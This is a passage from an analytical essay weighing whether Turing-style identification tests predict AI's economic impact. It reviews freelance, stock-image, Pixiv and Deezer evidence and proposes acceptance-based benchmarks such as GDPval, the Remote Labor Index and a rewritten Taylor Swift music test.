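| Conversation | 2025: interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 73% of the time | AI tools had already made customer-support staff more productive | Before |

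Some of these verdicts depend on which test counts. If Allen's win at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022 was a pass for illustration, the pass and the impact came within months of each other. The verdict on writing assumes untrained judges. In 2025, a panel of frequent AI users was almost never wrong about whether a text was AI-written, so if the test requires experienced judges, AI writing had not yet passed and the impact came first.

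The conversation row rests on customer support research, which Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* cites as evidence that access to AI tools raises productivity. It first appeared in 2023, two years before GPT-4.5's result. The tools helped human staff, so the gain did not require any customer to mistake a machine for a person. The savings on graders in Texas do not belong in the essay row, because they came from a machine grading essays, not writing them.

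### Freelance jobs after ChatGPT

Freelance websites show the effects of a new technology early because clients hire for one short job at a time and can stop whenever they like. But a fall in writing jobs after ChatGPT's release proves little by itself, since the whole website may have been losing business. Economists therefore use a difference-in-differences design, in which they take the change in the number of jobs that AI can do and subtract the change over the same period in jobs that it mostly can't. The result is a good estimate of AI's effect if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

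Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, applied this design to about 1.4 million job posts from a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared writing, software and engineering jobs with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they considered more manual. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for the first group fell 21% more than those for the second. Posts for writing jobs fell 30% more, software and web development 21% and engineering 10%.

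The 30% comes from averages in the paper. The logarithm of the number of writing posts per country per week fell by 0.49, compared with an average of 0.13 for the three kinds of manual job. The difference is 0.36, and e^−0.36 is about 0.70, so writing posts fell by about 30% relative to manual job posts.

Writing jobs fell by a large amount in either comparison, about 22% relative to data entry alone and about 34% relative to audio or video alone. The first figure is smaller because data entry itself fell much more than audio and video did.

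The result for images is less certain. Demirci and colleagues report that graphic design and 3D modelling posts fell 17% relative to manual jobs after image generators arrived. But in their data, design and modelling rose from 27.6% to 30.2% of all posts while manual jobs rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, so both shares grew by nearly the same proportion. The 17% estimate gives a country with a handful of posts as much weight as one with thousands, so it may describe the typical country better than the platform's total business. For writing, comparing shares of all posts still gives a relative fall of about 29%.

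Demirci and colleagues also found that job types lost more posts when more people searched Google for them together with ChatGPT. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches went with 8% fewer posts. This is only a correlation. Clients may have stopped hiring because they learned about ChatGPT, or people may have searched for it because the work was already moving to it.

### Why another study found a 2% fall

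*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) used the same design on the website Upwork but followed freelancers instead of job posts, using the work histories of about 80,000 people from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. Designers and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

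These losses are small for most people in the study. The average freelancer earned around $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is about $10 a month.

This estimate is much smaller than 30% partly because the two studies measure different things. Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had active profiles in April 2023, which can understate the loss. Suppose 100 writers share 100 jobs, AI removes 30 of the jobs, and 28 writers give up and delete their profiles. The remaining 72 share 70 jobs, so each has lost only about 3% of their work on average, although the market has shrunk by 30%. Counting job posts can overstate the loss, because many posts never lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues saw as few as a quarter do so, which means some of the missing posts would never have led to paid work.

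Hui and colleagues could see only work done through Upwork, so a writer who found clients elsewhere would look like one who had lost income. In a Brookings article, they reported that the declines were still widening after six to eight months, so the losses may have grown since.

Freelancers with better reviews and longer records lost at least as much as others, and possibly more. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI helps weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a reputation.

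Later research is consistent with this. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell for work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, and fell most for the shortest jobs. Results were mixed for jobs that AI complements. The *Management Science* version of the Demirci study, also called *Who Is AI Replacing?*, adds that the remaining freelancers faced more competition for the jobs that were left.

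### A picture market that admitted AI

In December 2022, a large stock-image website began to accept AI images. It required artists to label them and, because of copyright concerns, banned AI images featuring real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied what followed by comparing 1,445 subjects that were open to AI images, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brands that were not.

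This market is unusually informative about indistinguishability because buyers could see which images were made by AI and paid the same price for every image. If they had wanted human work for its own sake, they could have bought it at no extra cost.

Many buyers chose AI images. In the latest figures, presented in May in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), total sales rose by 82% while sales of non-AI images fell by 28%. For every 100 images that the market would have sold without AI, it now sold about 182, of which 110 were made with AI and 72 without it. About a quarter of the AI sales replaced sales of other images, and the rest were new.

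The number of active artists who worked without AI fell by 29% and their output by 15%. The remaining pictures were slightly better on average, which suggests that weaker artists left. This differs from Upwork, where the most successful freelancers had no protection. The fixed price may explain the difference, since artists with great reputations could not charge more on this website and so had no premium to lose.

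The study's design has weaknesses. Artists who lost sales of tennis ball images may have turned to photographing branded goods, which would enlarge the comparison group and make AI's effect look larger than it was. Artists who switched to AI may also have dropped out of the count of non-AI artists without losing any income. Goldberg and Lam could not see sales records, so they counted an image as sold if the website showed that it had ever been sold.

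### Illustrators on Pixiv

The best evidence on illustrators comes from Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post anime- and manga-style drawings. On October 3, 2022, the company behind NovelAI, a writing tool, launched an image generator that drew well in this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. A comic needs characters who look the same in every panel, and the generator's results varied too much from one picture to the next.

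*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists, excluding anyone who posted AI work. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists had adopted it. Illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to paid subscriptions or similar pages cut them by 14.3%.

Kim and colleagues also found signs of how this happened. Viewers bookmarked each human illustration less often after the launch. Artists who mainly drew characters from franchises that attracted many AI pictures cut back more than others. The most exposed artists also avoided the tags most common on AI pictures and spread their work over more franchises.

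Uploads don't measure income, but they fell more among artists with something to sell, which suggests that money was involved. Pixiv labels AI pictures, so they could draw attention away from human artists without passing as human work. This began two years before Alexander's test.

Image generators can lower prices as well as sales. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used the leak of an image generator as a natural experiment on a Chinese website where clients commission art. Average prices fell by 64%, but that alone doesn't show what artists earned, because lower prices can bring in more orders.

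### Earnings across the arts

One would expect AI to do the most damage on websites for freelancers and illustrators, so evidence from them may overstate the harm to creative work in general. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis (2026) summarises his study of US artistic occupations, which uses payroll data and household surveys that include the self-employed. He compared occupations with more tasks that language models could do or help with to those with fewer, before and after late 2022.

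He found no clear short-run collapse in earnings, with most estimates near zero and a few slightly positive. The evidence on employment was mixed, with some estimates of weaker growth in the more exposed occupations. Hours changed more clearly than earnings. If people worked longer for the same money, their hourly pay fell, which the earnings figures alone would not show.

This is the main evidence against a general collapse, but his measure of exposure covers language models and not image generators. An illustrator may therefore count as less exposed than a copywriter and end up in the comparison group. If image generators hurt illustrators while ChatGPT hurt copywriters, the comparison would show little difference between them.

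Other evidence on jobs is even weaker at showing cause. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites payroll data in which early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell sharply relative to that of older workers. Companies may have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as high interest rates. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), researchers interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 used AI for work and 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, with 13 in both groups. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI at most 15 minutes. These interviews help explain how freelancers experience the change, but 30 interviews can't show how much income freelancers have lost to AI.

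### Half the uploads, hardly any listeners

Music is the clearest case of AI work that many people can't recognise as AI but few people play. The evidence comes from Deezer's AI detector. The news site Music In Africa published Deezer's figures for November 2025 in *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025), January 2026 in *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and April in *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The October figures come from Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

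| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Fraudulent part of those streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% |
| April 2026 | Over 65,000 | 44% | 1–3% | About 85% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% |

If 85% of streams of AI tracks are fraudulent, real listening to those tracks makes up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. In April, AI tracks' share of uploads was at least about a hundred times their share of real listening. Across the whole catalogue, only 8% of streams were fraudulent.

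Streaming fraud explains much of the flood of AI tracks. Somebody who wants to collect royalties with bots needs many cheap tracks to spread the fake plays across, but doesn't need anyone to like them. According to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, Deezer announced in July that it would delete AI tracks linked to fake plays, as well as those that nobody had played for six months.

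Deezer's refusal to recommend AI tracks also keeps the listening figure low. Interest might be several times higher on a service that promoted them. However, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025, as people who had viewed it positively changed their minds.

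Many listeners have some AI music without knowing it. In a survey that Deezer published in November 2026, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, 57% had at least one such track. If these two separate groups were alike, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their own playlists. However, one track among hundreds is a tiny share of a person's listening.

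### A forecast of lost royalties

CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, expects far more damage than these figures show. According to Deezer, which took part, a study by CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, are at risk by 2028.

Music revenue has risen so far. *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that the latest collections by CISAC's member societies were a record, just over 11% higher than a year earlier, helped by a one-off effect at the US body that collects songwriters' streaming royalties. Worldwide revenue from recorded music rose 6.4% in 2025 to $31.7 billion, its eleventh rise in a row (Beach, 2026, *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan*). In the United States,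 it grew 6.9% in the first half of 2026, faster than inflation, according to the record companies' trade body (RIAA, 2026).

These totals don't refute the forecast, which is for 2028 and covers revenue "at risk", not revenue that creators will certainly lose. They also can't show what would have happened without AI. If the industry would otherwise have grown by 9%, then AI reduced its revenue even though it grew by 6.4%.

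The streaming figures are a better check. Services generally divide royalties by share of plays, so AI tracks with 0.45% of genuine plays would earn about 0.45% of the money. They would need more than 50 times that share to earn a quarter of it. This makes a 25% loss through streaming by 2028 look unlikely, unless the large services start to promote AI tracks.

But composers could also lose income outside streaming. A café or advertising agency that generates its own background music no longer pays anyone for it, and that loss does not appear in Deezer's streaming figures. These buyers resemble the clients who stopped posting freelance writing jobs, and losing their business is what would make CISAC's warning plausible.

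### The case for watching the tests

Commercial writing supports the idea that these tests give early warning. Untrained readers could not reliably recognise GPT-3's articles in 2021, about a year before the freelance writing market began to fall sharply in late 2022. Job posts also fell more for writing than for design, and people in the studies Ramos reviewed were worse at recognising AI text than AI images.

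In a test of AI-generated single illustrations and whole comics in October 2022, the comics would probably have been much easier to identify as AI work, because the characters' appearance kept changing. The test would then have correctly predicted that illustrators on Pixiv would suffer more than comic artists. Tests may have looked like bad predictors partly because testers chose the wrong thing to test, such as a one-minute extract when buyers want a whole work.

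The lack of impact in music and fiction may also be temporary, because companies need time to build products, and publishers and record labels need time to change their contracts. A forecaster who dismissed GPT-3's test result in early 2022 because no economic impact had followed would have looked wrong a year later.

### The case against

The same facts also support a simpler explanation, that releases matter more than tests. GPT-3 could already write passable articles in 2021, but writing jobs fell only after ChatGPT made such text free and easy to get. Passing the test did not help anyone predict when those jobs would fall. Prices, ease of use and the number of users would have been better predictors.

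AI has also had economic impact without passing these tests. Illustrators lost work before AI art could fool professional artists. Buyers of stock images chose pictures labeled as AI-generated. Software jobs fell 21% relative to manual jobs, although the code did not need to pass as human-written.

AI can also pass these tests without having much economic impact. Listeners have great trouble recognising AI songs, but hardly anyone plays them. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for human more often than they did real people, but the gains in customer support had come earlier, from tools that weren't meant to pass as human.

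The case against the tests as predictors is stronger. They seem to help somewhat in predicting which kinds of work are exposed, but much less in predicting when the effect will arrive or how large it will be. However, six kinds of work are too few to settle the matter, and the order of events in the table is only a correlation. Even the best freelance studies can show at most that a product's release reduced demand. They cannot separate the effect of indistinguishability from the effects of price and speed.

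### Why recognisable work sells and passable work may not

Clients usually care whether a picture is good enough for its purpose at its price, not whether it could pass as human work. Suppose a café owner can pay a designer $150 for a menu illustration and wait four days, or make one in fifteen minutes with a $10 subscription. She will choose AI unless the designer's version is worth at least $140 more to her and worth the wait, even if every customer can see that a machine drew it. Knowing that judges can tell AI pictures from human ones 90% of the time would not help her decide.

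On the stock-image website, AI images sold well even though they were no cheaper for buyers. They were so cheap to make that artists uploaded many more of them, so a journalist looking for a particular scene was more likely to find it. AI therefore gained sales by supplying scenes the site had lacked, as well as by undercutting people.

Work that passes can still fail for other reasons, such as poor reliability. Suppose 5% of a model's texts contain a serious mistake that no reader would notice. If a mistake in a product description costs the seller $200, the expected cost is $10 a text, far less than a writer's fee. If a mistake in a leaflet about medicine doses costs $50,000, the expected cost is $2,500, and the buyer will pay a person to write the leaflet or at least check it. The two texts could do equally well in an identification test. Benchmarks of paid tasks, such as GDPval and the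 Remote Labor Index, come closer to measuring this difference.

Legal rights can keep AI out of a market however good its work is. The stock-image website banned AI from pictures of brands and required a signed release from anyone shown in a picture. Fewer non-AI artists left markets for pictures of people than left markets for pictures without them. Clients also need someone to be accountable for the work. Demirci and colleagues left legal and accounting work out of their main comparison because some clients required a qualified lawyer or accountant. An AI system could write a letter that passes for a lawyer's and still not meet that requirement.

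Finally, some people want a human maker. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54% of respondents said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Readers rate the same story lower when they believe AI wrote it. This preference seems to matter most when people follow a particular maker, as fans of a singer do. Buyers of stock photographs rarely know the photographer's name, which may be why labelled AI pictures could take over so much of that market while AI songs have barely reached listeners.

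## Which tests would make better milestones?

For forecasts of economic impact, a better milestone is whether a client or employer would accept the AI's work, even if a judge can tell that an AI did it. Tests of this kind already exist. The hardest for AI in 2025 was the Remote Labor Index, on which the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. An identification test is still the right choice for milestones about impersonation, but testers would have to run it more strictly than most have so far.

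### Work that is better than any person's

Turing and Feigenbaum both noticed that judges could identify a machine because its work was too good, and no change to the rules of an identification test removes this problem. As an AI system improves from a low level, the judges' accuracy falls towards 50%, but it rises again if the system keeps improving, because judges can pick out the better work. An accuracy of 80% could therefore mean that the system writes clumsy essays or that it writes better essays than any student.

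This can start well before AI outdoes every human. In the Reading exam trial, only 16% of student scripts scored above the AI's median. A marker who labelled every script above that median "AI" would have caught half the AI scripts and wrongly flagged 16% of the students'. If the two kinds were equally common, the marker would have been right 67% of the time using only the grade.

Speed can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check. No team of people works that fast, so a judge who knew the start and finish times could identify the machine without reading the proof.

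A machine can hide its superiority, as GPT-4.5 did when its persona disguised how much it knew. A milestone that a system can reach only by performing below its ability is a poor measure of what it can do. Blind comparisons avoid this problem, because a system that beats professionals 90% of the time scores higher than one that beats them half the time.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a blind comparison of professional work. It covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations, those with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take about seven hours on average. In one, described by Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical equipment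 manufacturer has to prepare a price quote that meets certain World Health Organization standards.

Other professionals in the same occupation rank unlabeled work from the AI and the human, spending over an hour on each comparison. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In October 2025 the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

When graders declare ties, an AI that is as good as the professionals scores above 50%, because ties count in its favour. If 20% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 40% and lose 40%, so its score would be 60%. A forecaster should therefore compare wins with losses. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%, so it had more than two wins for every loss.

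Scores may not rise much further even if the models improve, because some tasks leave little room to do better than the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that testers could replace the human work with a strong model's work and keep measuring. The testing company Artificial Analysis already runs a version of this in which an AI judge compares models only with one another. This can rank new models, but it can't show how much better they are than the professionals.

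The score also partly reflects presentation. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* says AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and less because of factual errors. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt to check its work and inspect its layouts, along with some improvements to its tools. Clients care about layout, but so did the hurried essay markers Perelman criticised, and little is known about how GDPval's graders weighed appearance against substance.

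The comparison may not be fully blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised a response as AI-written might have marked it down, as readers do with stories labelled that way.

GDPval's main weakness as a milestone is that each task comes with everything the worker needs. In an ordinary job, people spend much of their time finding out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context in one experiment, the models did worse.

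The choice of tasks matters too. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of all work activities, more than any other benchmark in the comparison. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider this breadth a mistake because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the strongest models. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. That makes sense for predicting where the best models will matter first, but a forecast about the whole economy needs the ordinary tasks too.

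### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an acceptance test. It collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on Upwork. Each has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took 29 hours and cost $633 on average, although half cost $200 or less.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote. The AI passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Failures included corrupt files and eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

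Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the summer of 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The top score has doubled four times in 13 months. It can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%, so the past rate doesn't indicate when AI will complete the remaining projects.

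Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the judging is reliable, because nearly every project was failing. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would have agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement will be much more informative now that the best system passes on two projects in five, though Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

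The evaluators also know which work is the professional's, because they use it as the reference, and this could bias them against the AI. A pass mark of 100% would also be unfair because a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. A better milestone would be for AI to pass as often as second freelancers hired to do a sample of the projects.

Replacing the human evaluators with software would make the test cheaper but much less reliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%, though the judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Such a judge can miss problems like one in a GPT-5.5 project for a client who wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image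 generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, and an evaluator has to open the model to notice.

### Why the two gave such different pictures

In October 2025, GDPval suggested that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, while the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none of their work. Both count the share of tasks on which the AI does at least as well as a person, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the difference.

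The difference between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results comes mostly from the kind of work they include. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes it to the content and context of the tasks. Most GDPval tasks produce text or an office file, while the Remote Labor Index contains many animations, 3D models and floor plans. Its organisers could use only projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which favoured visual work. They also excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Even in 2025, AI's few successes in the index included report writing, simple data graphics, logos and sound editing.

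Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects, which take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. This explanation now seems less likely, because the Center for AI Safety later found that success rates did not fall for projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes, but they still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

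The early tests also held the models back. According to Brand and Burnham, each system had one hour per project and little professional software. By the summer of 2026, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 applications and a second AI that criticised its drafts. Better equipment therefore explains some of the rise, but not all of it. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with nearly the same equipment, although it also had a larger budget.

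The gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores has narrowed since the start of 2026 but hasn't closed. It was about 45 percentage points in October 2025 and 70 in February 2026. The Remote Labor Index score is now 41.3% and GDPval scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 59 points. If the best GDPval score is still at least 74%, the gap is at least 33 points.

### FrontierCode

Open-source software has its own acceptance test, in which a maintainer decides whether to merge each proposed change into the shared code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the coding company Cognition built the benchmark around this decision because models had already shown they could write correct code. Code that works can still ignore a project's conventions or be hard to read, which matters because somebody will have to maintain it.

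Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version of the test, in which an AI agent works alone to fix one real problem in a real project. Hidden tests check whether its fix works, and a scoring guide written by maintainers covers style, the project's conventions and whether the change breaks anything else. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the next month, at 49.1%.

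A maintainer writes the scoring guide but doesn't decide whether to accept the AI's change, so the score only predicts acceptance. Maintainers also turn down good code because they don't want the feature or don't trust the contributor. The problems come from public projects, so a model may have seen the original fix in training. A stricter milestone would use problems newer than the model's training data and compare the model's acceptance rate with that of experienced human contributors, whose changes maintainers also often send back.

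### The economic Turing test

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test that lasts months. As *Economic Turing Test* summarises it, an employer contracts an AI agent for one or three months to do a particular job. The agent passes for that job if the employer decides to keep it and only then learns that it is a machine. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived when machines can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. An occupation in which two million people earn $100,000 would count as much as one in which five million earn $40,000.

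This test covers things that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out, such as unclear instructions, colleagues and mistakes that surface weeks later. The employer judges the worker before learning that it is a machine, so a dislike of AI can't affect the judgment. A machine that outperforms people can still pass, unless it works so fast that the employer guesses early that it is a machine.

The test needs a human baseline, because employers don't keep every human contractor. Suppose they keep 70%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate for machines is no more than ten points lower, a tester would need about 260 contracts with machines and 260 with people in each occupation. At $5,000 a month for three months, the human contracts alone would cost $3.9 million per occupation. The employers would also have to agree in advance that some of their new workers might be machines, which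 would make them more suspicious.

Epoch AI has tried a smaller version on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held AI systems to the standard they expect of their colleagues. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two newer models and four others, none of which met the standard for an employee.

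An AI that averages 65% might not be able to do 65% of the job. If every report needs a correct chart and a sound argument, an AI that always gets the chart right and the argument wrong meets half of the requirements but delivers no usable reports. Epoch AI's tasks also come from one research organisation, so they are weak evidence about other employers.

### Market measures

A forecaster could skip these tests and wait for AI's share of spending, employment or listening to reach some level. Nobody can object that such a milestone is artificial, but Patwardhan and colleagues call such measures lagging indicators, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that AI use at work is widespread but shallow.

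Market figures are also slow to show causes. Monthly jobs data show that employment fell in an industry but not why, as The Argument notes, and economists often have to wait for more data to find out.

Spending is an especially poor measure when AI makes something cheap. If cafés got half their menu illustrations from AI at $1 each and the rest from designers at $150, AI would do half the work but account for less than 1% of the spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, none of which appears in spending figures.

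Mazeika and colleagues offer a compromise called autoflation. It measures how much cheaper a fixed set of projects becomes when the client always uses the cheapest acceptable work:

autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest acceptable work) / (cost with people only)

Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200 from freelancers, and an AI can do only the first, for $50. The total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,850, so autoflation is 7.5%, although the AI has automated a third of the projects. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the real projects, but they accounted for only 1.2% of the money.

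The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A client who tries an AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails saves money only if the attempt costs less than the AI's success rate times the freelancer's price. With a 41.3% success rate and a $200 project, the attempt must cost less than about $83, including the client's time to check the work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project.

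Rules, taste and fraud can also change market figures when AI's ability stays the same, as has happened with AI's share of music streams. A market milestone should therefore specify the rules it assumes, for example "fully AI-generated tracks reach 10% of genuine streams on a service that recommends them on the same terms as other music".

### When an identification test is the right one

If the concern is that criminals will clone a customer's voice to get into a bank account, the test should measure whether the bank's staff can tell the clone from the customer. Staff would hear a random sample of cloned calls mixed with real customers' calls over the same phone lines. They should have practised on clones from the same system and know that some of the calls are fake. A second test, on staff who don't know they are being tested, would show how much of this fraud gets through today.

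The tester should report both how often people accept fakes and how often they reject the real thing, because the two errors do different harm. Suppose a bank's trained staff reject 70% of cloned calls and 10% of real ones. They are right 80% of the time when half of the calls are fake. But if only one call in 1,000 is fake, more than 99% of the callers they turn away will be real customers. The bank would then have to choose between annoying its customers and accepting the fraud, even though its staff can clearly hear a difference.

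The bank should also fix an equivalence margin in advance, so that it can't take reassurance from a test that is merely too small.

### Rewriting the Taylor Swift milestone

The same rules can turn the Taylor Swift milestone into a question that a forecasting site could resolve. The question would be whether an AI system will pass the following test by the end of 2029.

| Part of the test | Rule |
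|---|---|
| Artist | Taylor Swift, or another singer with at least ten US Top 40 songs, who agrees to take part |
| Human songs | All 12 songs on an album that the public has not yet heard |
| AI songs | 12 songs that the organisers draw at random from 100 by one system, with no person choosing or editing them |
| Judges | 100 devoted fans, 100 musicians or producers, and 100 regular users of AI music generators |
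| Preparation | Judges know that some songs are by AI and practise on 20 labelled songs |
| Task | Each judge hears eight complete songs in a supervised room and labels each one "human" or "AI" |
| Pass mark | The 90% interval for the judges' accuracy lies between 40% and 60%, and no group of 100 reaches 60% |
| Check | Judges also hear two songs by a 2023 generator, and the test is void if they spot fewer than 70% of these |
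| No test held | The question is void |

The system may write and discard any number of drafts, because Swift does too. The question is void if nobody holds a test, so the forecast is about ability. A date forecast on Metaculus also depends on whether and when someone holds the test.

The 40% to 60% margin looks loose, since lay viewers can already spot AI pictures about 60% of the time, but the small number of songs makes it necessary. Some songs sound more human than others, whoever made them. Suppose the share of judges who call a song human varies from song to song with a standard deviation of 15 points. With only 24 songs, the 90% interval for accuracy would extend about five points either side of the result, even with a million judges. To have a good chance of showing equivalence within five points, the organisers would need about 80 songs, 40 of them new ones by Swift.

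With 24 songs and 300 judges, the interval extends about 5.5 points either side of the panel's score, so the system passes only if that score falls between roughly 46% and 54%. If AI songs were no easier to recognise than the artist's own, the system would pass about four times in five. If judges could really spot its songs 60% of the time, it would pass at most one time in 20. At a true rate of 55%, it would pass about four times in ten, so forecasters would still have to allow for luck.

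The separate limit for each group keeps the average from hiding a skilled minority. If producers were right 65% of the time and everyone else guessed, the panel's overall accuracy would be 55%, which might be low enough to pass, but the producers would probably exceed their own limit of 60%.

The judges never say whether they enjoyed the songs, so an AI could pass by matching a dull album, and it could fail if its songs were clearly better than the album. Asking the judges afterwards which songs they would play again would add a blind comparison with little extra work, but it should count as a separate question. Even if no listener can identify the AI's songs, software might.

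The test covers only imitation, so it can't show whether a system could develop a style of its own that people would want to hear. It also can't show whether fans would keep listening once they knew Swift hadn't written the songs. And it requires an artist to agree to lend an unreleased album, though she may have good reason to want the machine to lose.
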